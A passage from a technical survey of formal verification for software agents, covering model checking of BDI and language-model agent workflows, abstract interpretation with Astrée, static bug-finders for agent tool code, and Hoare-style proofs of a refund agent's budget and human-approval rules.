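**Symbolic search** handles whole sets of states at once. Instead of listing the states, the checker stores a formula such as "the agent is at *read* and `spent` is between 0 and 100", then computes a formula for all the states reachable in the next step. It stops when a step adds no new states. In the refund agent, the possible totals are 0 to 100 after one request, 0 to 200 after two, and 0 to 500 after five, and no later request adds a new total. Checkers classically store the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that keep only one copy of identical parts. These work well when the states follow a regular pattern, but Dennis and colleagues warned in 2011 that the diagrams for realistic systems are still huge.

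**Partial-order reduction** cuts the number of orderings a checker must explore when several agents run at once. Suppose three refund agents with separate budgets each handle one large request in five steps. Their steps can interleave in 756,756 orders, but if the amounts and the human's answers are the same, every order ends in the same state. The checker can then follow a single order, provided the property doesn't depend on which agent acts first.

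The reduction must not merge orders that lead to different results. Suppose two agents share one budget, `spent` is 450, and each agent has a request for 50. If one agent finishes before the other starts, the second agent refuses its request. If both agents run the budget test before either pays, both tests succeed and the total reaches 550. P1 holds for either agent alone but fails for the pair, so the checker has to explore both orders.

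**Bounded model checking** checks only runs of up to *k* steps, where *k* is chosen in advance. The checker writes those steps as one formula, with a separate copy of each variable for each step, and adds the condition that the property fails somewhere within them. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. This often finds faults quickly in programs that are too large to search completely.

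A bounded search can miss a violation that lies one step beyond its bound, so finding nothing is not a proof. With the slip `if spent <= 500` on line 9, a search of five requests finds nothing, but a search of six finds a violation, such as six refunds of 100. Finding nothing proves the property only if somebody shows that the bound is long enough. For P1, six requests are enough, because the payment that first takes the total above 500 must start from a total between 0 and 500, and the agent can reach every such total in at most five requests. This argument comes from outside the search, and for a larger program it may be hard to find.

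### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Much of the practical experience with model checking agents comes from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Besides beliefs, introduced in the previous section, these agents have desires, which are long-term goals, and intentions, which are the goals they are currently pursuing. A programmer writes a library of plans, each specifying what to do when a certain event occurs and certain beliefs hold. BDI agents suit model checking because the reasons for each decision are explicit data, so programmers can write properties about them.

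In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues verified programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, by translating them automatically for existing model checkers. One of these was Spin, which has its own modelling language. Spin needs a finite model, so the user had to limit how many beliefs, pending events, intentions and messages an agent could hold. These limits are safer than the length limit in bounded model checking because exceeding one, such as the limit on intentions, stops the verification with an error instead of going unnoticed.

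Their case study has two cleaning robots on a 5 × 5 grid with two pieces of garbage in random places. The first robot searches for garbage and carries it to the second, which burns it. The first robot's arm may fail to pick something up, but never more than twice in a row. The team checked six properties and proved five.

The checker found a counterexample to the sixth property, which had seemed obviously true: whenever the first robot believes there is garbage where it stands, there will eventually be garbage where the second robot stands. In the counterexample, the first robot delivers the last piece, and the second burns it before the first has updated its beliefs. For a moment the first robot still believes the garbage is there, but no more will ever arrive. The mistake was in the property rather than the program. The checker had also found a real error in an earlier version, where the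 robot behaved inconsistently if it passed a second piece of garbage while carrying the first.

The other checker was Java PathFinder (JPF), which runs compiled Java programs on a special virtual machine. Whenever the program could continue in more than one way, JPF tries one, then backtracks and tries the next. Dennis and colleagues built Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) on top of it. AJPF comes with a toolkit for writing interpreters for BDI languages, including the team's own language, Gwendolen. It checks the agent's real program rather than a model. The team translated the cleaning robots into Gwendolen and checked one of the five proved properties again:

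| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, on the translated AgentSpeak program | 333,413 | 66 seconds |
| JPF, on the translated AgentSpeak program | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes |
| AJPF, on the Gwendolen program | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF explored about a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took almost 500 times as long. Spin explored about 5,000 states a second, while AJPF took more than a second per state, because a single step of the agent involves many low-level Java instructions. The hardware is old and JPF has since become much faster, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

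To limit the number of states, AJPF has to detect when it has returned to one it has already visited. If the refund agent kept a running count of its requests for use in the shop's statistics, no state would repeat and the search would never end. JPF therefore lets the programmer mark variables for the checker to ignore when it compares states. This is safe for a statistics counter, but if the checker ignored `spent`, it could skip states that break P1. AJPF usually checks properties only at the end of each reasoning cycle, the round in which an agent takes in information, picks a plan and acts on it. It would then miss a belief that appears and disappears within one cycle.

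The team also tried AJPF on auctions and on a scheme for sharing out tasks. In one auction, three agents could bid 100, 150 and 200, and the two weaker bidders could combine their money to win with 250. In the task-sharing scheme, with three bidders and one task, the search explored between 79 and 294 states, depending on the property. Each additional agent multiplied the number of states, and the largest examples had about half a dozen agents.

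One way to save time is to run the program only once. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster used AJPF to build the state graph and then passed it to Spin. Their example was an agent leading a formation of four satellites, and the basic property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened. They then added assumptions one at a time, such as "if the leader has told satellite 1 its position, it eventually believes that satellite 1 is holding it". AJPF on its own took 11 minutes for the basic property and 22 minutes with four assumptions. With a fifth, it crashed with a stack overflow while building the automaton. Spin checked each property, including the one with five assumptions, in 4 to 24 seconds, but AJPF still took 11 to 22 minutes to build the graph. The two-stage method therefore saves almost no time for a single property, but several properties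 can share one graph. It also has a larger trusted base, since the result depends on two tools and the translation between them. The team can also export the graph to PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities.

All of these tools require the user to write temporal logic. *CAN-verify*, by Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, presents a tool that aims to remove this requirement for programs in CAN, a BDI language. The user writes requirements as English sentences with a fixed form, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", and the tool translates them into temporal logic. It also checks by default whether each task can fail, and can repeat the analysis from several sets of initial beliefs.

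In one example, a drone samples dust and takes photographs at the same time. The tool reported that the mission sometimes fails. This can happen because the dust task takes the working memory and later needs the storage, while the photo task takes the storage and later needs the memory, so each can end up waiting for the other. When the programmer makes the drone do the tasks one after the other, the mission always succeeds. State explosion is still a problem. For a robot that patrols a building, the time needed to build the state graph rose from a few seconds to a couple of hours as the team increased the number of floors to 20. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a tool that people use while designing an agent.

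They also criticise checking the real program, because Gwendolen always picks the first plan that applies, whereas a BDI language usually allows any applicable plan. A proof about a Gwendolen program may therefore depend on the order of its plans, and may not hold under another interpreter. AJPF's result is more useful for a shop that is about to activate one program on one specific interpreter.

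Industries with strict safety rules have also taken an interest in these methods. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose a BDI agent for a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste, partly because AJPF could verify the agent's decisions before anyone uses it. They describe a design but have not built the rover.

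### Workflows of language-model agents

By 2026 researchers had turned to verifying agents built on language models, and Dantas and colleagues describe model checking as the most common algorithmic basis for doing so. A checker can't enumerate the states of a language model, but it can search the workflow around the model and allow for every choice the model might make.

Agentproof, a tool by Xavier and colleagues, does this for four popular frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Developers use these frameworks to define an agent's steps and the permitted transitions between them. The frameworks represent workflows differently. LangGraph has an explicit graph, while CrewAI has a list of tasks whose order depends on a setting. Agentproof converts them all into one kind of graph and labels each step by type, such as tool, language model, human or branching point. The team estimates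 that describing their eight-step email-sorting agent by hand for Spin would take about 60 lines.

The tool then makes two kinds of check. Structural checks use only the shape of the graph. For example, the tool searches backwards from the exits and reports any step that the agent can reach but can never finish from. This check found a brainstorming workflow in which the agents take turns forever. The second kind tests rules about the order of actions. The tool turns each rule into an automaton, forms its product with the graph and searches for a violation, as described above. The largest product in the evaluation had only 24 pairs, from a workflow of 12 steps and an automaton with two states.

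The headline results, from 18 workflows that the team wrote themselves, look weaker on closer inspection. Five workflows (27%) had structural defects. Two of these have dead ends and one never finishes, but the other two have only labelling faults: a branch with the wrong type and a tool step that doesn't list its tools. Ten workflows (55%) broke the human-approval rule, but the basic check behind this figure tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A refund agent that pays first and asks the human afterwards would pass. The team concedes that some of the ten may not need a human step, because they do low-risk work. The stricter path check described in the first section is optional, but developers should use it.

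Even the stricter check depends on recognising which steps involve a human. In LangGraph workflows, the tool searches for the word "human" in a step's name. It would miss a step called `manager_approval` and raise a false alarm. Worse, it could accept a step called `human_readable_summary` as an approval.

The tool also ignores branch conditions, which keeps it sound with respect to the graph but causes false alarms like the one about small refunds in the first section. The team has not measured how common these are. The claim of under a second for 5,000 steps also needs qualifying, because the measured time of about 105 milliseconds covers only the structural checks on artificial graphs and doesn't include the product with the rules.

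The rule language has a more serious problem. The team's rule for email is `draft_email -> F human_review`, which should mean that a human eventually reviews every draft. This is a liveness property, but the tool handles only safety properties. Its automaton therefore reports a violation only if the agent drafts a second email before anyone has reviewed the first. An agent that drafts one email, sends it without review and stops doesn't violate the rule. The rule for software releases, `deploy -> F approve`, requires approval after the release instead of before it. The language can't refer to the past, and its "until" doesn't accept "not", so a developer can't directly write "no release until somebody approves".

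Some work presented as model checking only monitors recorded runs. *AgentVerify* (2026) has "LTL Model Checking" in its full title and describes a finite model of an agent in which the language model may make any choice. A search of that model would cover every run. In the experiment, however, the tool checked recordings of tasks the agent had already carried out, so the results don't cover runs that didn't occur.

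The tool was also tested on only 15 artificial scenarios, where it scored 86.67% for accuracy, against 80% for simple conditions checked before and after each action. The difference amounts to one scenario and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.43). A version that checked its rules while the agent ran scored only 6.67%, because the violations stretched over more steps than its time limit covered. One of the tool's rules has the same flaw as Agentproof's release rule, since it accepts human confirmation that comes after a critical action. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

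Neither project has tested long tasks. The workflows of Xavier and colleagues have 5 to 12 steps, and the recorded runs in *AgentVerify* have 8 to 42. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable, keeps the intended meaning of the rules, and leaves the agent useful. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the most important open problems.

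## Abstract interpretation: computing with ranges instead of values

The 20-state model of the refund agent worked because somebody chose which details to drop. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, makes this simplification systematic. An analyser runs the program on summaries, such as "`spent` is between 0 and 300", rather than on particular values. One summary can stand for any number of states, so the analyser can work directly on source code without a finite model. But a summary may also cover states that the program never reaches.

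### From values to summaries

An analyser's abstract domain is the set of summaries it can use. One of the simplest domains records only the sign of each variable. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) applies it to a function that divides by repeated subtraction. The analysis shows that the quotient is never negative, but it can't show the same for the remainder, because subtracting one positive number from another can give either sign. The interval domain is more informative because it records a lowest and a highest value for each variable.

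The analyser has a rule for how each kind of statement changes a summary. If `spent` is between 0 and 300 and `r` is between 1 and 100, then `spent := spent + r` puts `spent` between 1 and 400. In each branch of a test, the analyser keeps only the values that could lead there. After `if r > 50`, `r` is between 51 and 100 in the true branch and between 1 and 50 in the false branch.

Where two branches meet, the analyser joins their summaries into the smallest summary that covers both. Joining 1–50 and 51–100 gives 1–100, which is exact. Joining 0–10 and 90–100 gives 0–100, which adds 79 whole numbers that neither branch can produce.

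The start of a loop is also a meeting point, because the program can reach it from the code before the loop or from the end of the loop body. The analyser works out the effect of the body, joins the result with the summary it started from, and repeats until another pass leaves the summary unchanged. Such a summary is called a fixed point.

### Why the summary covers every run

Write γ(S) for the set of states that a summary S describes. The analysis is sound if its rules meet three conditions:

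- The first summary describes every state in which the program can start.
- If a state is in γ(S) and a statement turns it into a new state, then the rule for that statement turns S into a summary that describes the new state.
- The join of two summaries describes every state that either of them describes.

Suppose S is a fixed point at the start of the refund agent's loop. Every run begins in γ(S). If a run is in γ(S) when the agent starts on a request, the summaries cover it at each step of the loop body, so it is in γ(S) again when the next request arrives. By induction, this holds after any number of requests, so S is an invariant, which the analyser has found without human help. If no state in γ(S) violates the property, then no run violates it.

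The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a bad state in γ(S) may be one of the extra states that the program can never reach. The argument also requires the fixed point, because a range computed after three passes covers only runs of up to three requests.

### The budget limit with intervals

P1 requires `spent` to stay at or below 500. At the start of the loop `spent` is 0, and each request `r` is between 1 and 100. When the test `spent + r <= 500` on line 9 succeeds, `spent` can be at most 499, because `r` is at least 1. Line 11 then adds `r` to `spent`.

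As in the previous section's symbolic search, the range of `spent` grows by 100 with each pass until it reaches 0–500. On the sixth pass, the test cuts the range to 0–499, line 11 adds at most 100, and the range becomes 0–599. A seventh pass changes nothing. Since 599 is above 500, the analyser reports a possible violation of P1.

This is a false alarm. The test allows a total of 499 only with a request for 1, and a request for 100 only with a total of at most 400. But intervals keep a separate range for each variable and don't record which values occur together, so the analysis combines a total of 499 with a request for 100.

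A programmer can remove the alarm by storing the new total before testing it:

```
    t := spent + r
    if t <= 500:
        pay(r)
        spent := t
```

On the sixth pass, `t` is between 1 and 600. The test narrows this range to 1–500, and `spent` receives the narrowed range. The range of `spent` stays at 0–500, which proves P1.

| Passes through the loop | `spent`, original code | `spent`, rewritten code |
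|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–0 | 0–0 |
| 1 | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| 2 | 0–200 | 0–200 |
| 5 | 0–500 | 0–500 |
| 6 | 0–599 | 0–500 |
| 7 | 0–599 | 0–500 |

Both programs make the same payments. The rewritten one is easier to analyse because its test limits the same variable that the program later copies into `spent`.

### Tracking how variables are related

A relational domain records facts about several variables together. One such domain uses linear inequalities like `spent + r <= 500`. In the original code, the analyser keeps this inequality after the test. Line 11 then stores `spent + r` in `spent`, so the new value is at most 500. In the rewritten code, the analyser gets the same bound by combining `t <= 500` with `spent = t`. The range of `spent` settles at 0–500 in both versions, and P1 holds.

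The extra precision takes much more computation. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) note that the complexity of using general linear inequalities grows exponentially with the number of variables. They used octagons instead, a domain that allows only inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c and whose running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. An octagon can express `spent + r <= 500`, but the analyser also needs a rule for line 11 that uses it.

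Even octagons were too slow for a program with about 10,000 global variables, so the team applied them to small groups of variables that appear together in the code. In one program this produced 2,600 octagons with about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, so later runs could leave out the rest.

P2, the rule about human approval, causes a similar false alarm. Small requests reach line 9 with `r` between 1 and 50 and `approved` false, while large ones reach it with `r` between 51 and 100 and `approved` true. After the join, `r` is between 1 and 100 and `approved` may be true or false, so the summary includes an unapproved payment of 90.

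Blanchet and colleagues have two remedies for this pattern. One is a decision tree that stores separate ranges for each value of a yes-or-no variable. The other is to delay the join and analyse the rest of the code once for each branch. Either would prove P2. Using either throughout a program takes a lot of computation, and the team found that decision trees worked best with no more than three yes-or-no variables in a group.

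### Widening: jumping ahead so that the analysis ends

Six passes take little time, but a budget of 5 million would need 50,000. The range of a variable that counts requests forever would never stop growing. Analysers therefore use widening, which replaces a growing bound with a guess large enough to stop the growth.

Plain widening replaces a rising upper bound with infinity. In the rewritten refund code, the first pass raises the upper bound of `spent` from 0 to 100, so the range becomes 0 to infinity. The next pass changes nothing, and the analysis ends with a range that is correct but useless for P1.

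Narrowing tries to recover the lost precision by running the loop body again from the widened range, this time without widening. Miné shows this working on a loop that adds 1 to X while X is below 40. Widening gives X a range of 0 to infinity. On the extra pass, the loop test limits X to 0–39, and the addition gives 1–40. Joining this with the starting value 0 gives the exact range, 0–40.

Narrowing fails on the refund agent. `spent` is 1–500 on the path that pays, but it keeps its old range of 0 to infinity when the human refuses a request, so joining the two paths makes the upper bound infinite again. *When the decreasing sequence fails?*, by Halbwachs and Henry, shows the same failure in a program that counts to 60 and starts again. Narrowing finds the limit if the program counts on every pass, but not if it counts only when a signal arrives. They point out that programs that repeatedly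 sample their surroundings often have this form, and most agents do too.

They solve this by restarting the analysis from a part of the result that is still precise. For the rewritten refund code, that part is the range 1–500 just after a payment. Combined with the starting value 0, it gives the range 0–500, which the loop preserves.

A simpler repair is to give widening a list of thresholds to try before it jumps to infinity. With 500 on the list, the upper bound jumps from 100 to 500, and the next pass confirms that it holds. A badly chosen threshold cannot produce a false proof, because the analyser accepts a range only after checking that the loop preserves it. If the list had 1,000 but not 500, the analysis would end at 0–1,000 and would not prove P1.

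Analysers often take thresholds from the constants in a program's conditional tests, which would include the 500 on line 9. Powers of two are also common when the aim is to rule out overflow. With powers of two, the range of `spent` in the original refund code settles at 0–1,024, which is too wide to prove P1 but shows that `spent` fits in a 32-bit integer.

Adding a threshold doesn't make intervals track relations between variables. With intervals and the original code, the range 0–500 doesn't hold, because the next pass raises the upper bound to 599, and the analysis moves on to the next threshold or to infinity. Linear inequalities also need a threshold, because plain widening still drops the upper bound on `spent` and the refusal path again prevents narrowing from recovering it.

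*Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1992) showed that infinite domains with widening are more powerful than a finite list of ranges fixed from the start, which would avoid the need for widening. For the main loop of one program, the analyser built by Blanchet and colleagues found an invariant containing over 16,000 numerical constants. At most 550 of these appeared in the program's text, and nobody could have listed the others in advance.

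### Working through the alarms

Suppose the programmer makes the mistake from the first section and writes `if spent <= 500` on line 9. The interval analysis now settles at 0–600, compared with 0–599 for the correct code. The two reports look almost the same, but only the alarm about the faulty code is real. Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm, and a sensible start is to look for a concrete run that breaks the property, for example with bounded model checking.

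If there is no such run, the developer can refine the analysis, rewrite the code or add an assumption.

Blanchet and colleagues mostly refined the analysis. They started with a program that had run for 10 years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analysis lost information. If the domain could express the missing fact, they made the widening or the rule for a statement more precise. If not, they designed a new domain. A single fix often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms, because a range that is too wide in one place affects all the code that uses it.

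Simple algebra can prevent some losses of precision. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − 0.2x between −0.2 and 1, because it treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Simplifying the expression to 0.8x first gives the exact range, 0 to 0.8. According to *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, this technique and a related one removed up to hundreds of alarms on some programs.

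Refinement requires specialists, and Cousot warns that automatic refinement is inefficient and may never finish. A small team would do better to rewrite the code, as with `t` above. Blanchet and colleagues couldn't do this because a proprietary tool had generated most of their code and the manufacturer couldn't change how it was produced.

Assumptions also helped with another large group of alarms, which concerned counters of external events. An analyser that allows the program to run forever must report that such a counter can overflow. Each counter rose at most once per clock tick, so the team bounded the counters by supplying a maximum operating time. A shop could protect a request counter in the same way by restarting the agent every night, but the proof would then depend on the restart, which also resets the budget.

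Astrée, the analyser that Blanchet and colleagues built, is sound only up to the first error with unpredictable consequences, such as a read beyond the end of an array. In Cousot's example, a program makes such a read and then reaches an assertion that always fails. Astrée reports the read but not the assertion, because it treats execution as ending at the read. Developers therefore have to rerun the analysis after fixing this kind of error.

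### What the method suits

Abstract interpretation works best for questions about which values can occur at a given point in a program, such as whether a divisor can be zero, whether an index can run past the end of an array, or whether an agent can make more than 20 tool calls on one request. Researchers also use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs of neural networks.

Abstract interpretation also works on text. An analyser can summarise each text variable as a set of possible strings to find out which hosts an agent's code can contact. If the refund agent looks up exchange rates at an address written in the code, the set has one member. If a language model writes the address, the summary becomes "any text" and the analyser raises an alarm, unless guard code first checks the address against a list of permitted hosts. The same approach works for file paths.

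Abstract interpretation is less suited to rules about the order of events. The summary at a program point merges all the histories that lead there, so "`spent` is between 0 and 500" doesn't show whether an approval came before a payment. An analyst can turn this question about order into one about a value by adding a variable that records the state of the automaton for P2. This works for a rule with a few stages, but when a rule depends on a long sequence of events, the joins tend to merge states that must stay separate to check it, and model checking is usually the better choice.

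Liveness is harder still to check, because the fixed point lists states the agent may be in but doesn't show that the agent ever leaves them. The over-approximation may also include an endless run that the real program cannot produce. A deadline, like the one-hour limit for the approver, is easier to check than P3, because analysers can compute an upper limit on the running time of code with bounded loops.

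### Astrée and Airbus

The best evidence that the method works on large programs comes from aircraft software. Astrée checks C programs for errors such as overflow, division by zero and reads outside an array. The main program in the 2003 study had 132,000 lines. Refinements to the analyser cut the number of false alarms on it from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. On the largest program, leaving out the useless octagons cut the running time from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time.

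Later results were better still. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that Astrée raised no false alarms on two programs that control aircraft in flight. The analysis took 1 hour for a program of 70,000 lines and 10 and a half hours for a more complex one of 380,000. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) also reports no false alarms for a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines. Because Astrée is sound, an analysis without alarms proves that the program has none of the run-time errors Astrée checks for.

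Airbus began moving formal verification tools from research to its development teams in 2001. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes two of these tools that are based on abstract interpretation. aiT computes an upper limit on a task's running time, and Stackanalyzer computes one on its stack memory use. Both work on the compiled program, and aiT includes a model of the processor. Airbus used the tools' results as evidence under DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software. Astrée was still being validated at the time of the paper, although it could already analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms.

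These programs were unusually easy to analyse in some respects. A tool generated most of the code from control diagrams. Each program is one endless loop that reads inputs, computes and writes outputs, with no recursion and no memory allocation at run time. The researchers also spent years adapting Astrée to this family of programs. A typical agent written in Python, with web requests and third-party libraries, has none of these advantages, so similar figures are unlikely. But a developer can make the guard code around an agent easier to analyse by keeping it small and writing it in an equally restricted style.

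### Bug-finders for agents' tool code

Many static analysis tools are bug-finders, which look for faults without trying to cover every run. Cousot gives the commercial analyser Coverity as an example. A bug-finder may skip code that is hard to analyse or suppress warnings that are probably false, which can make it more useful in daily work than a sound analyser that raises thousands of alarms. But a program may still be faulty even if a bug-finder reports nothing. Most of the tools available for agents' code are bug-finders.

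Several of them use data-flow analysis, which follows information through a program. This can be a form of abstract interpretation with labels instead of ranges. The analyser might label a customer's message "untrusted" and a record from the shop's order database "trusted". Copying a value copies its label, and combining a trusted value with an untrusted one gives an untrusted result. With only two labels, the analysis soon reaches a stable result, so it needs no widening. The analyser raises an alarm if an untrusted value can reach `pay` without a check.

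Barke and Murali propose checks of this kind for agents that call tools. When an agent exchanges items from an order, the item numbers should come from an earlier look-up of that order, so the model can't invent them. The refund tool's interface could also require the amount to be positive and no larger than the order's total. They have not tested these proposals in an experiment.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools from 2026. Agent Audit combines data-flow analysis of Python agents with searches for exposed passwords and excessive privileges. AgentRaft follows calls from tool to tool to find agents that pass on more data than they should. A system by Adam and colleagues summarises what each tool can do and checks whether the agent runs it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access.

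Hou and colleagues' own tool, IAL-Scan, looks for loops in which an agent could keep calling a model or a tool without limit. One example is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Each attempt costs money and makes the conversation longer.

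IAL-Scan builds a graph of the program's loops, model calls, tool calls and transitions between agents, and finds the cycles in it. It then checks whether a fixed limit covers each cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because the model may never produce the output that triggers the exit. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count as a limit on the loop around it.

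The team ran the tool on 6,549 projects with 33 million lines of Python. The static analysis found 340 suspicious cycles. A language model, GPT-5.5, then discarded those it classified as harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers inspected these and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, there was a limit in a place the tool had missed, such as a framework's default setting.

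The precision is impressive, but it doesn't measure missed faults. The team found seven of these by examining extra reports from two simpler methods, and there may be others that all three methods overlooked. The language model's filtering also varied, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults in three runs on the same 340 cycles. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept only 41, even though it left more reports for people to read. The static stage gave identical results each time, so a developer for whom a missed fault would be serious is better off reading its full list.

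### Code that isn't there yet

Python and JavaScript let a program choose or load code while it is running. Suppose the refund agent lets a language model choose the tool by name:

```
tool = getattr(tools, name)
tool(r)
```

Here `getattr` looks up a function in `tools` by name. If `tools` contains only `ask_human`, `pay` and `reply`, a sound analyser has to allow for all three. It then correctly reports that the agent can pay without passing the budget test.

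If the program can also load plug-ins from the internet, or run text as code with `eval`, the analyser has no list of functions to consider. In Python, loaded code can usually change variables elsewhere in the program, including `spent`. To stay sound, the analyser must assume that every variable the code can reach may have any value after the call, so it can prove almost nothing about the budget.

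Many tools avoid this loss of precision by ignoring calls whose targets they can't identify, which makes the tools unsound. When IAL-Scan can't determine which function a call leads to, it marks the call as unresolved and doesn't add a definite connection to its graph, so it can miss a loop that passes through that call.

Developers can avoid most of the problem by restricting the program. A fixed table of permitted tools gives the analyser a short list of possible calls. If the agent must run model-written code, it can do so in a separate process that cannot access `spent` or the payment tool and can only send refund requests to the guard code. The analyser can then treat the generated code as part of the environment, which may request any amount at any time. The proof of P1 still holds because it depends only on the guard code.

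## Theorem proving: deriving the property from the program

Theorem proving derives a property from the program text by the rules of logic. Its formulas use variables instead of specific numbers, so one proof can cover every budget the shop might set. But someone has to supply the invariants. The analyser in the previous section found the range of `spent` by itself, whereas a prover mostly checks a range that a person or a language model has proposed.

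### From code to proof obligations

The basic statement is the Hoare triple, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple `{P} S {Q}` means that if the precondition P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For example, `{spent = 300 and r = 80} spent := spent + r {spent = 380}` is a true triple.

A tool called a verification condition generator turns such triples into proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that no longer contain any code. It has a rule for each kind of statement:

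- **Assignment:** for `x := e`, take what must hold afterwards and replace `x` with `e`. If `spent <= B` has to hold after `spent := spent + r`, then `spent + r <= B` has to hold before it.
- **Test:** the proof may assume the condition in the true branch and its opposite in the false branch. Both branches must lead to the postcondition.
- **Tool call:** each tool has a contract with its own precondition and postcondition. The agent's code must establish the first and may rely on the second. The contract also lists what the tool can change. If the contract for `pay` doesn't rule out a change to `spent`, the proof has to allow for any value of `spent` after a payment.
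- **Loop:** nobody knows how often the loop will run, so the generator can't go through the passes one by one. The developer writes down an invariant, and the generator asks for proofs that it holds at the start, that one pass preserves it, and that it implies the property.

In Dafny, developers write preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. Dafny then converts each method into proof obligations and sends them to an automatic solver (*Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, 2024).

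### The budget limit for every budget

Let B be the budget, so that line 9 of the refund agent reads `if spent + r <= B`. The natural invariant at the start of each request is that `spent` lies between 0 and B. It gives three obligations, where `=>` means "implies":

```
Start:       B >= 0   =>   0 <= 0 <= B

Payment:     0 <= spent <= B  and  r >= 1  and  spent + r <= B
             =>   0 <= spent + r <= B

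No payment:  0 <= spent <= B   =>   0 <= spent <= B
```

The start obligation comes from line 1, which sets `spent` to 0. It holds as long as the budget isn't negative, an assumption nobody had written down.

The payment obligation covers the path through lines 10 and 11. The new total must lie between 0 and B, so the right-hand side is that condition with `spent + r` in place of `spent`. The upper bound is the test on line 9. The lower bound holds because adding a positive amount to a total of at least 0 gives a positive total.

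The last obligation covers requests that the human refuses or that fail the budget test. `spent` doesn't change on either path, so the invariant still holds. By induction, it holds at the start of every request, however many came before it. Since `spent` changes only on line 11, it can't exceed B in the middle of a request either, which proves P1. The interval analysis raised a false alarm on this code because it didn't keep the relation between `spent` and `r`. The proof does keep it, and uses the inequality from line 9 at line 11.

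None of the obligations fixes the budget at 500 or limits `r` to 100. The model checker's search of up to 501,000 states also covered any number of requests, but only for a budget of 500 and amounts up to 100. A budget of B gives up to 1,000 × (B + 1) states, or about 5 billion for a budget of 5 million. No finite search of this kind can cover every budget.

A proof also shows where it uses each assumption. If `r` could be negative, the upper half of the payment obligation would still hold, but the lower half would fail for `spent` = 0 and `r` = −100. Such a request lets the agent pay out more than its budget in total. A developer using the shorter invariant `spent <= B` would have got a valid proof of P1 and no warning about this problem.

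These obligations concern ideal integers, which have no largest value, so proving them does not rule out overflow on a real machine. In Java, for example, a 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, and larger results wrap round to negative numbers. Suppose B is that maximum, `spent` is 2,147,483,600 and a customer asks for 100. The sum wraps round to −2,147,483,596, which is below B, so the agent pays and goes over budget.

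Writing the test as `r <= B - spent` avoids this, because the invariant keeps `B - spent` between 0 and B. A verifier that models machine integers requires a proof that the result of every addition fits. Storing money as floating-point numbers can also cause errors. On most machines 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so an agent with a budget of 0.3 would wrongly refuse a refund of 0.2 after paying one of 0.1.

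### Recording which request the human approved

As with model checking, a proof of P2 that relies on `approved` would also succeed for the faulty agent that asks for approval only once. The proof has to refer to the specific request that the human approved. A developer can add a variable `n` that counts the requests and a variable `ok` that holds the number of the last request a human approved. Both start at 0.

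```
 3      read r;  n := n + 1
 4      approved := false
 5      if r > 50:
 6          approved := ask_human(r);  if approved: ok := n
 7          if not approved:
 8              reply "no" and go to the next request
 9      if spent + r <= B:
            prove here:  r <= 50  or  ok = n
10          pay(r)
```

These are ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. The compiler leaves them out, and the real program may not read them.

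For amounts up to 50, the statement before line 10 is immediately true. For larger amounts, the agent has run line 6 and gets past line 7 only if the answer was yes, in which case `ok` equals `n`. Neither variable changes before the payment, so P2 holds. In the faulty agent, the second customer arrives with `n` = 2 and `ok` = 1, and the agent skips the question, so the proof fails.

If a language model could revise `r` between the approval and the payment, the human could approve a refund of 80 and the agent could pay 95, and this proof would still succeed. The developer would need a third ghost variable for the approved amount.

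### Replies that depend on the human

For P3, the developer can add a ghost variable `replied` that becomes false when the agent reads a request and true when it replies. Every path through the loop body ends with `replied` true. However, a Hoare triple only states what holds if the code finishes. If the human never answers at line 6, the body never finishes, and the triple remains true even though the customer waits forever.

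The proof must therefore also show that the body finishes. The body contains no inner loop, so it is enough to add to the contracts of `ask_human` and `pay` the earlier assumptions that every call to these tools eventually returns.

Suppose instead that the agent waits an hour and asks again, up to three times. The new inner loop needs a variant, a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below 0. The number of attempts left meets both conditions, so the loop ends after at most three hours, whether or not the human answers.

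### Solvers and proof assistants

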